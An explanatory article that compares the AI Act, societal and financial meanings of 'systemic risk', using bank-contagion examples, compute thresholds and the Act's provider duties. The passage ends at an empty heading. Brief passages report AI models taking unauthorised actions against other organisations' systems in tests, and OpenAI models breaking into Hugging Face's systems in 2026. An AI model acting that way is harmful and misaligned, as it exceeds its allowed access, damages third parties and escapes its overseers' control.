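# What "systemic risk" means in AI law, safety research and finance

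## The term and its main uses in AI policy

In banking policy, systemic risk is the danger that a financial system breaks down as a whole, because the failure of one institution spreads to others or because many institutions fail together. People who study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the term and use it in several senses. The differences matter in practice because, in the European Union, a company whose AI model has "systemic risk" in the legal sense must assess and reduce that risk, while the makers of other models have lighter duties.

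"Systemic risk" has three common meanings in AI policy. In the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, it means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations, systemic risks are harms that arise when AI development and use change people's behaviour, organisations or social structures. In finance, and in AI research that borrows from it, the term means the risk that a whole system breaks down because failures spread between its parts or many parts fail at once.

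The short names for these are the AI Act meaning, the societal meaning and the financial meaning. A fourth, the platform-law meaning, comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lists societal harms that very large online platforms and search engines must assess. Specialists know that the term has several meanings, and Bengio and colleagues warn in their glossary that the AI Act uses it differently.

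### How the term reached AI policy

Systemic risk entered policy most notably with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, a central bankers' study of how banks settle payments with one another, according to Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. A 1998 EU directive was meant to reduce this risk in payment and securities settlement. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU defined systemic risk in the 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole. The term moved into technology law with the Digital Services Act of October 2022. In 2024 it appeared in the interim international scientific report on AI, published in May, and in the EU's AI Act, adopted in June. Lawmakers had added systemic risk to the Act late in the drafting, after ChatGPT drew their attention to general-purpose models, as Carey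 (2025) recounts in *Regulating Uncertainty*. The first full international report followed in January 2025, and in July 2025 the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance. The second international report appeared in February 2026. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office began to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Amendments a few weeks earlier had left the Act's definition of systemic risk unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

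### Risk, models and the firms that handle them

There is little disagreement about the word "risk" itself. The AI Act's definitions (*Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition) and the glossary of Bengio and colleagues both describe it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Neither includes a formula. A common method is to multiply the two, so that a one-in-ten chance of losing €1 million and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing €1 billion both come to an expected loss of €100,000. A mid-sized bank could absorb the smaller loss but might not survive the larger one, so it helps to look at probability and severity separately as well. Some harms are too hard to measure for either approach. Carey points out that dangers from AI in medical equipment or critical infrastructure are fairly tangible and measurable, whereas threats to democracy or fundamental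 rights are diffuse and hard to quantify.

A *model* is the trained program, and a *system* is the product that someone builds around one or more models. ChatGPT is a system; in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. The line between the two is not always clear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". For present-day neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

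Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether a fault lies in an AI model or in the system built on it. In China, Sun and colleagues report, a court convicted the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, over obscene material because components of the application had drawn the material out of the underlying model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the model may still have contained the data.

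The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. The requirements for AI systems depend on the context in which people use them. The obligations for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use, as the European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. A large language model that drafts letters, writes software and answers legal questions fits this description, unlike a program that only flags suspicious card payments. As a rough guide, the Act's introductory recitals state that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. In their report, Bengio and colleagues use the looser term "general-purpose AI" to mean either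 a model or a system.

*Training compute* is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would take about twelve days to reach that threshold. The European Commission estimated that such a training run would cost tens of millions of euros. Compute is easier to measure than ability, and a developer can estimate it before training ends.

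In the legal sense, a *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A *downstream provider* is a firm that builds a model into its own system, and it often stands between the model's developer and the organisation that finally uses it. One company can hold several of these roles. A bank that buys a finished chatbot is a deployer, but a bank that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model and runs it under its own name is also the provider of that system. A firm that retrains a model on its own data may become the provider of a new model, and the Commission has called it difficult to say when this happens.

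The *value chain* is the sequence of firms and products through which a model reaches its users. It can run from the model's developer to a software company that builds on the model, then to a bank that buys the software and a customer who applies for a loan. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", but *Article 3* does not define "value chain".

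### Systemic, systematic and high-risk

*Systemic* is easily confused with *systematic*. *Systematic* means regular or methodical, so a systematic error recurs whenever the same conditions do. *Systemic* means belonging to a system as a whole. A credit program that undervalues the income of every self-employed applicant makes a systematic error, but the error is not systemic if only one small lender uses the program, because the damage stays with that lender and its customers. An error can also be both. Hacker and colleagues describe firms in hiring, lending and content moderation that all rely on a leading language model with systematically biased outputs. Because the firms share the model, the bias reaches across whole sectors.

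The established finance term "systematic risk" adds to the confusion. It means the part of an investment's risk that comes from movements of the whole market, which an investor cannot remove by holding many different assets. Share prices can rise and fall together for years, exposing shareholders to a lot of systematic risk, while banks and payment networks work normally.

*High-risk* is a legal category for AI systems in the AI Act. Whether a system belongs to it depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider has in mind and describes in the product's documentation. *Article 6* (European Commission edition) sets out two routes into the category. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, where the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The second covers uses listed in an annex,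 such as assessing people's creditworthiness (DLA Piper, 2026). Some listed systems are exempt, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Under the amending law that the Council of the EU (2026) published in July, the main duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

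High-risk is therefore a separate category from systemic risk, not a milder or stronger grade of it. If a bank scores loan applicants with a small statistical program that has no general abilities, the system is high-risk but doesn't pose systemic risk under the AI Act. A frontier model that people use only to write and translate text may carry systemic risk in the Act's sense without any high-risk use. Both sets of rules can also apply at once. When a company builds a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring product, the obligations for high-risk systems apply in addition to those for the model, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *General-purpose AI models*.

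### One example, three meanings

Suppose a developer releases one of the most capable general-purpose models in the world. A software company builds it into a product for banks, and within three years forty banks use the product to assess loans, answer customers and check their own code. The product works well, and the banks close call centres and lay off many of their loan officers.

Under the AI Act, systemic risk depends mainly on what the model can do. A model that can find faults in a bank's code may also help a criminal find them, whether or not any bank has bought it. The number of banks using the model also matters somewhat, because the definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, and wide reach is one way to have it. If the forty banks switched to an older and much weaker model, they would still depend on a common supplier. But the risk would normally fall outside the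 Act's category, unless the Commission designated the model because its impact equals that of the most advanced ones.

The societal meaning concerns the change in the banks and in the lives of the people who worked there. Loan officers lose their jobs, and the remaining staff may come to accept the product's recommendations without much thought. Bengio and colleagues discuss both effects, on the labour market and on human autonomy, in their chapter on systemic risks. These effects do not require a malfunction, because the banks need fewer staff when the product works well. A weaker model could have the same effect if it were good enough for the job.

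The financial meaning applies because forty banks rely on one model. If an update causes the model to underestimate the default risk of a certain type of borrower, all forty make the same bad loans in the same months. Economists call this a common exposure. If some of the banks then fail to repay other banks, the losses spread to institutions that never used the model, which is called contagion. Neither process requires an especially capable model. A single faulty update would do less damage if each bank used a different model, although Hacker and colleagues warn that models with similar training data or architectures can still fail together.

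The platform-law meaning does not apply to the forty banks as described. It would become relevant if a very large platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) offered the same model to the public. The high-risk category applies because of the loan assessments alone, and would apply even to a single bank with one loan officer.

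## Systemic risk as failure that spreads through a connected system

The financial meaning is the oldest of the three, and experts have never agreed on its wording. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, defined it as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in individual parts. They considered it evidence of systemic risk when most or all of the parts move together, as when banks across a country fail in a cluster or the prices of many securities fall at once.

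Kaufman and Scott found that other authors used the term for three processes. A *macroshock* is so large that it hits most of the economy at almost the same time. A *chain reaction* spreads through direct ties, from each failed bank to its creditors. A governor of the Bank of England compared such firms to roped mountaineers, who can pull one another off a rock face. A *common shock* can spread without direct ties. When a bank fails, depositors and investors withdraw money from other banks with similar exposures before working out which are sound, so even healthy banks lose funds for a while.

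Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, objected that existing definitions disagreed about both the trigger and the consequences. He proposed one in which an economic shock, such as the failure of a market or an institution, sets off a chain of failures or of significant losses at financial institutions, making capital more expensive or harder to obtain. Markets matter as much as banks because companies now raise most of their money directly from investors. One of Schwarcz's examples is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost hundreds of millions of dollars after Russia defaulted on its bonds in August 1998. The US Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of the fund's debts because it feared that the fund's trading partners would otherwise all rush to close their positions, which could have shut some credit markets for days.

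In the 1990s, Kaufman defined systemic risk in terms of "cumulative losses" along a chain of institutions. Schwarcz quoted this as one of three definitions that were inconsistent with one another, and Hacker and colleagues mistakenly attribute it to Schwarcz.

The EU's legal definition is looser. Article 2(c) of *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy, meaning the production and trade that finance serves. In 2019 the EU extended the definition to cover the economies of individual member states.

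The forty banks that share a loan-assessment model show how the definitions differ. Suppose they make up most of a country's banking system and a faulty update ruins them all in the same month. Kaufman and Scott's definition would cover the joint failure, whatever its cause. Schwarcz's would also require a chain of failures or losses, followed by scarcer or more expensive credit. Article 2(c) specifies neither a trigger nor a chain, so whether it applied would depend on how badly the disruption could hurt the economy.

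### Contagion in a chain of three banks

Suppose bank A owes bank B €10 million, and B owes bank C €8 million. B has €6 million in capital and C has €5 million. Capital is what a bank would have left if it sold everything it owned and paid all its debts, so it measures how much the bank can lose before it becomes insolvent. If A fails and pays nothing, B loses €10 million, which is €4 million more than its capital, and fails as well. If B then pays nothing to C, C loses €8 million and also fails, even though it had lent A nothing. If B had held €11 million in capital, it would have absorbed the loss and paid C in full, and only A would have failed.

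The result depends on B paying C nothing. B's debts exceed its assets by only €4 million, so if an administrator sells those assets at their full value, B's creditors lose €4 million between them, and C survives even if it bears the whole loss. C could still fail if its loss grew beyond €5 million, perhaps because the administrator had to sell B's assets quickly at low prices, or if it needed its money before the administrator could pay it out.

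Recovery rates matter just as much in real cases. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected all the creditors, so no chain of failures could start. According to Kaufman and Scott, congressional staff later calculated that without this protection, no banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 10 cents on the dollar, but 27 would have if they had lost 60 cents, more than ten times the actual loss.

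Kaufman and Scott also describe a simulation by the economist Craig Furfine, based on loans between American banks in early 1998. If creditors lost 40% of what they had lent, the failure of the largest borrower brought down two to six other banks, which held less than 1% of all bank assets. If creditors lost 5%, no other bank failed.

From this and other evidence, Kaufman and Scott concluded that trouble at American banks had rarely, if ever, made solvent banks insolvent. Trouble did spread, but almost exclusively to banks with similar exposures. They wrote before the 2008 crisis, and the record of the 1930s is disputed. Schwarcz cites one estimate that contagion and related cash shortages caused between a third and a half of American bank failures from 1929 to 1933, and another study that attributes most of the failures to weaknesses within the banks.

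### Common exposure in ten banks with one model

If trouble spreads mainly between banks with similar exposures, their similarities may matter more than their debts to one another. Suppose ten banks each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail in the same year is about one in 16,000. But if all ten rely on the same AI model, and the model has a 5% chance of having a fault that would ruin every bank using it, the chance that all ten fail together is one in twenty.

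The expected number of failures is 0.5 in both cases, and each bank's risk is the same, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference. Ten banks with a shared model get through a year without any failure 95% of the time, compared with about 60% for ten independent banks. But their bad years are far worse, because all ten fail together and no bank is left to take over the customers, as the other nine could if only one failed. This is why *macroprudential* policy, which deals with the financial system as a whole, is needed in addition to the supervision of individual banks.

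Most real cases lie between the two extremes. Banks that use the same model still have different borrowers and amounts of capital, and some have staff who would notice the fault in time.

### Algorithmic monoculture and interacting agents

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. The interim international report of 2024 warned of such single points of failure, and Hacker and colleagues place the problem at the first of their four levels of systemic risk. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times, whereas the farming analogy suggests that a more accurate shared algorithm improves decisions until an unexpected shock makes them much worse.

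In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, their rankings are identical, including any mistakes, so the second firm hires the candidate ranked second. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it chooses from the remaining candidates using an independent ranking.

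The proof assumes that the firm choosing second would rather have an independent ranking than an equally accurate copy of its rival's. It also assumes that the second firm benefits when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because the first firm then tends to leave better candidates behind. Under these assumptions, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use regardless of what the other firm does, even though the two hires would be better in total if neither firm used it.

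The argument turns on the point at which the algorithm is only just worth using. Let *F*(A) and *F*(H) be the expected value of the first firm's hire when that firm uses the algorithm or a human evaluator. Let *S*(A,H) be the expected value of the second firm's hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second a human evaluator, and so on for the other combinations. A firm has an equal chance of choosing first or second. If its rival uses the algorithm, it is therefore indifferent between the two methods when

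*F*(A) + *S*(A,A) = *F*(H) + *S*(A,H).

Because fresh opinions are valuable, the algorithm must be more accurate than the human evaluators to reach this point. The left-hand side is also the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both used human evaluators, the total would be *F*(H) + *S*(H,H), which is larger than the right-hand side because *S*(H,H) is larger than *S*(A,H) when a weaker rival is an advantage. So the firms would do better if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but the total is still lower than with human evaluators.

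The effect occurs only within a range of accuracy, since a nearly perfect algorithm would lead the two firms to the two best candidates. Monoculture lowers the average quality of decisions in the model, but nothing breaks down, so this harm from common exposure is not a systemic failure in Kaufman and Scott's sense. The harm may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss of welfare in a hiring market where firms receive advice and act in their own interest. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets, and leaves open whether this holds in other models.

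Software can also fail together without any shared algorithm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) studies harms that emerge when AI agents, programs that pursue goals autonomously, interact. Such harms are hard to foresee because nobody can deduce them from a single agent's behaviour. The study explores scenarios and does not measure how often such harms occur. In one scenario, trading agents in an electricity grid may follow one another and make prices volatile, or tacitly collude. In another, interactions between AI agents used in social welfare could amount to an unplanned system of social scoring.

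Darius and colleagues trace the term "systemic risk" to finance but use it more broadly, for risks that could affect a large part of society by harming its values, assets or goods. One of their examples is a blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-run grid, which fits finance's idea of a system failure. Another is the gradual polarisation of opinion on social media, where every component may be working as designed. They therefore take their mechanisms from research on connected systems, but their measure of harm is close to the societal meaning of the term.

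### What financial authorities say about AI

Financial authorities ask more narrowly how AI could disrupt finance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could cross borders, identified several vulnerabilities in 2024. It later summarised them as dependence on outside suppliers, correlated markets, cyber risk, and problems with the quality and governance of models. A follow-up by the Financial Stability Board (2025) included a case study of financial institutions' reliance on a few AI suppliers, covering how critical the suppliers are, how concentrated the market is, and how easily institutions could replace one supplier with another. The recitals of the European Union's 2010 regulation had already listed this last factor, substitutability, along with size and interconnectedness, as a key criterion for identifying systemically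 important institutions.

By August 2026, cyber attacks had become the FSB's most pressing concern about AI. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned of the risks from frontier models after tests in which advanced models had taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems. According to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, the letter urged financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". An attacker could cause such disruption by using a model to find a fault in software that many banks share, even if no bank uses the model itself.

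The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described another mechanism in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It warned that AI agents that respond to similar information or interact across financial institutions could amplify market volatility and pressure on liquidity, the ability to raise cash quickly without heavy losses. If many agents sell in response to the same news, prices fall, and the fall may lead other agents to sell too, even if each agent is acting sensibly on its own account.

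AI can also be a financial risk to people who never use it. The Bank of England estimated that large technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bond issuance by investment-grade companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). If investors lost confidence in AI, everyone holding those bonds would lose money at once. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also warned that problems with AI financing, energy and government debt could occur at the same time (Financial News, *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors*, 2026). The Financial Stability Board (2026) is concerned that optimism about AI, high share prices and investors' growing use of borrowed money could together make a future market fall worse.

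The bond figures are unusually precise. The authorities have few numbers for most of the other mechanisms, and the FSB acknowledged in October 2025 that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking them. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets were among the hardest risks to monitor, because data were limited and firms' use of AI was not transparent.

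### Tools for each mechanism

Schwarcz compares systemic risk to overgrazing on common land. Each firm keeps the profit from taking a risk, but much of the damage to the system falls on others, so no firm has enough reason to take less risk. The same could be true of a bank choosing an AI model. The bank benefits from picking the most popular model if it is also the best, but bears only part of the harm if the whole sector depends on that model. Regulators therefore have tools that act on many firms at once.

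*Capital buffers* work mainly against contagion, doing for real banks what the extra €5 million did for bank B. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Policy Committee kept a buffer of 2% in the autumn of 2026. Financial News reported later in November that the committee also kept a broader capital benchmark of 13% for major banks. Both are percentages of banks' assets, weighted by how risky the assets are. Capital can also absorb losses on bad loans that a faulty model has approved, but it does little for customers who cannot make payments because the model's supplier is offline.

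In a *stress test*, a supervisor imagines a severe event, calculates what each bank would lose and checks which banks would run out of capital. Furfine's simulation was a simple stress test for one kind of event. A test for AI could assume the sudden loss of a model that several large banks use. It would need to measure both how much money each bank would lose and how long the bank could operate without the model.

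*Circuit breakers* halt trading when prices fall too fast. American stock exchanges stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% in a day, stop again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. These rules have to be in place before trouble starts because, as Kaufman and Scott point out, the faster losses spread, the less time firms have to protect themselves. Speed is a particular problem with automated trading. The FSB has similarly proposed that individual firms set clear triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

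None of these tools makes banks less dependent on a common supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, addresses that dependence by letting European financial supervisors oversee technology companies that they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business is developing AI models. A bank that uses a language model through one of these cloud services may therefore also depend on a model developer that is not on the list.

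The European Systemic Risk Board has a broader remit but weaker powers. Under EU regulation, it can issue warnings and recommendations about any systemic risk to the EU's financial system. Recipients of a recommendation must follow it or explain why they have not.

### Whether the financial meaning works outside finance

The main attraction of the financial meaning is that it makes claims checkable. Anyone who says that AI poses this kind of risk has to say which system could fail, what connects its parts and how much loss each part can bear. Researchers can then work out whether the system would break down, and sometimes they find that it wouldn't. Kaufman and Scott found little evidence for the most feared kind of bank contagion, in which one failure causes a series of healthy banks to fail. Knowing the mechanism also helps in choosing a remedy. More capital at bank B would stop losses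 from spreading along the chain of three banks, while the ten banks that share one model need a second model or a way to work without any.

Outside finance, much of the necessary information does not exist. A bank's balance sheet measures its losses and capital in the same currency, but society has no equivalent, and people disagree about where the system in question begins and ends. Carey contrasts the well-documented failures of finance, which arise inside a network of institutions, with AI risks that are still speculative and arise partly from how models interact with society. Hacker and colleagues want AI policy to learn from finance, but they accept that financial markets have fairly well-defined rules and measures of capital, while AI systems are more opaque and more prone to feedback loops. If a popular model gave slightly wrong legal advice to millions of people, no one could say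 how many mistaken claims the courts could handle before the justice system counted as broken.

Finance also has trouble defining the boundary of systemic risk. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls Kaufman and Scott's definition probably the best so far, but finds the word "breakdown" quite vague. It asks whether anyone can tell precisely if the run on Northern Rock, a British bank, created a risk of breakdown in the financial system during the 2007–2008 crisis. Taylor, in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, argues that governments need a clear definition and measure of systemic risk to limit bailouts, since without them it is hard to say which failing firms do not qualify for rescue. Regulators have still made progress by measuring particular links, such as loans between banks, without first agreeing on the boundary of the whole system.

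The same approach can work for other systems with a measurable function. A power grid has reserve capacity, and a hospital has a certain number of beds. An investigator can ask how many hospitals in a region would have to turn patients away if one AI model went offline, and can answer without a theory of society. Darius and colleagues caution that failures spread differently in different domains, so a model of bank failures may be a poor guide to blackouts. The approach offers little help with harms such as political polarisation or the loss of human skills, because no identifiable part stops working and nobody has established how much of the harm a society can absorb.

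## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, and "systemic risk" is the category for the most capable of them. The Act applies the term to individual models, whereas in finance it describes how a system, such as a network of banks, could fail.

### How the category entered the negotiations

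The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no systemic-risk category. It sorted AI by use, and the Commission estimated that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5% to 15% of applications, as Kutterer recounts in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024). Firms that supplied pre-trained models only had to cooperate with the companies that built products on them. The Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers.

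National governments then changed course more than once. When Slovenia chaired their negotiations in 2021, its draft excluded general-purpose AI. France chaired next and added rules for general-purpose AI in high-risk uses. The governments agreed on a joint position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Kutterer notes that under that position, a developer could have avoided regulation by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of use.

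By January 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. The European Parliament had time to react because it was working more slowly than the governments. In June 2023 it voted to place duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", then a common name for general-purpose models. Whether to regulate these developers remained one of the most heavily lobbied questions until negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Under the deal, every provider of a general-purpose model would have duties on documentation and copyright, and providers of models with "systemic risk" would have additional duties. According to Kutterer, the deal combined the Parliament's substance with the governments' structure and elements of EU platform law, which already used the term "systemic risk" in its own sense.

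### The definition and its recitals

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so a risk can qualify before any harm has occurred. The harm must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

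Article 3(64) measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that led the field in 2024 may be unremarkable two years later, even though its capabilities have not changed.

Two of the Act's recitals, which guide the law's interpretation but do not create duties by themselves, explain the idea further. Recital 110 gives an open-ended list of examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, harmful discrimination, and disinformation. The list also includes the risk that an event sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community, which is close to the financial meaning of systemic risk. The recital adds that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities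 and reach, and can arise at any point in the model's life.

Recital 111, which explains the classification method, treats systemic risk as a result of particularly high capabilities. It uses training compute as one rough measure of those capabilities. It also notes that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

### Two routes into the category

Under *Article 51* (European Commission edition), a model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. It can have high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Or the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

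The presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to the capabilities route. Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance with a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. The factor of six is approximately the number of operations each parameter takes part in per token during training. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four more are used in calculating how to adjust the parameters.

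Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters, just below the threshold, and 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP for one with 120 billion, just above it. With this much data, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if the developer used 17 trillion tokens.

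The approximation leaves out some of the compute that counts toward the legal threshold. Recital 111 also includes compute used for other work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training on selected material). The 100-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if this work took more than 10^24 FLOP, one ninth of the compute used in the original run.

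The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the scope of these rules use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model which generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. They also include a rule of thumb that a firm modifying somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 120-billion-parameter model, that would be more than 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than a bank would normally use to adapt a chatbot.

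A model below 10^25 FLOP can still enter the category. It may have high-impact capabilities despite its modest training compute, or the Commission may designate it under Annex XIII. The annex lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
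- benchmark results and other evidence of capabilities, including autonomy and access to tools
- impact on the internal market through reach
- the number of registered end users.

The annex assigns no weights to these criteria, so the Commission has to judge the model as a whole. In its answers about AI agents, the Commission states that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Meeting this threshold does not automatically classify the model as having systemic risk, because reach is only one of the seven criteria.

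An older, weaker model could also enter the category through designation if enough firms relied on it. But this would be awkward to justify, since Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider the annex broader than the compute threshold but still closely tied to a definition that covers only the most advanced models.

### Notification and rebuttal

*Article 52* (European Commission edition) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model has high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will have them. A company that has reserved enough chips for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP will usually know before training ends that its model will have these capabilities. If the Commission discovers a model that it should have been notified about, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk.

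With the notification, the provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it could show that the model is weak despite the large amount of compute used, because the training run was unusually inefficient. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the model stays in the category if the Commission is not convinced. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

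Providers of models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, if they have new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, they can ask again six months later. This procedure doesn't cover models classified as posing systemic risk because of their capabilities. Article 52 therefore has no express procedure for declassifying a model that was once among the most advanced but has since fallen far behind, even though the definition of high-impact capabilities changes with the state of the art.

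The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### What providers must do

Article 55 sets out the extra duties. A provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. It must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must also record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Under the Act, these include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property or the environment. Finally, the provider must keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure against attack.

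*Article 55* does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and it leaves providers some choice in how to comply. They can follow a code of practice or a European harmonised standard, or demonstrate to the Commission that they have other adequate means of compliance. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarify that codes of practice do not create this presumption. For that reason, the regulation removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal implementing act, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

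### The case for a category based on capabilities

None of the forty banks that share one model trained it, and few could test whether it would help a criminal write an attack on a payment network. The developer can run that test once and correct any fault for everyone. Regulators can also question one firm instead of forty banks that might each blame the supplier. Under the governments' 2022 position, the developer could have forbidden high-risk uses in its terms and left the rest to its customers.

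Timing is another reason to regulate the developer. A company cannot recall the copies of a model once it has published the parameters, so it has to find dangerous capabilities before release. Some harm can also occur before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the company's report, quoted in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. The incident supports duties that begin during development, like those in Article 55. It doesn't show that tests before release find most dangers, and Recital 111 suggests that some capabilities become clear only later.

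The Act's approach can also be defended as a precaution. Advanced AI has no record of failures comparable to banking's, and if some harms are both very large and irreversible, a rule that required measured losses first would come too late. Hacker and colleagues report that Kutterer and other scholars see the systemic risk category more as a precaution under uncertainty than as a response to identified threats to a system's stability. That is a criticism if one expects the Act to follow finance, but a less damaging one if the purpose is to make companies look for dangers that no one has yet measured.

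Stout (2024), in *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act*, argues against precaution on the grounds that Europeans benefit from cutting-edge AI tools, and says that authorities should ideally not block deployment without evidence of tangible harm. Article 55 mostly avoids this conflict between precaution and access because it requires providers to test models, reduce risk and report, and classifying a model as posing systemic risk does not keep it off the market. Europeans lose more if a provider delays a European release because it doesn't know what the duties cover, and the wording of the definition leaves room for such doubt.

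### What "specific to" requires

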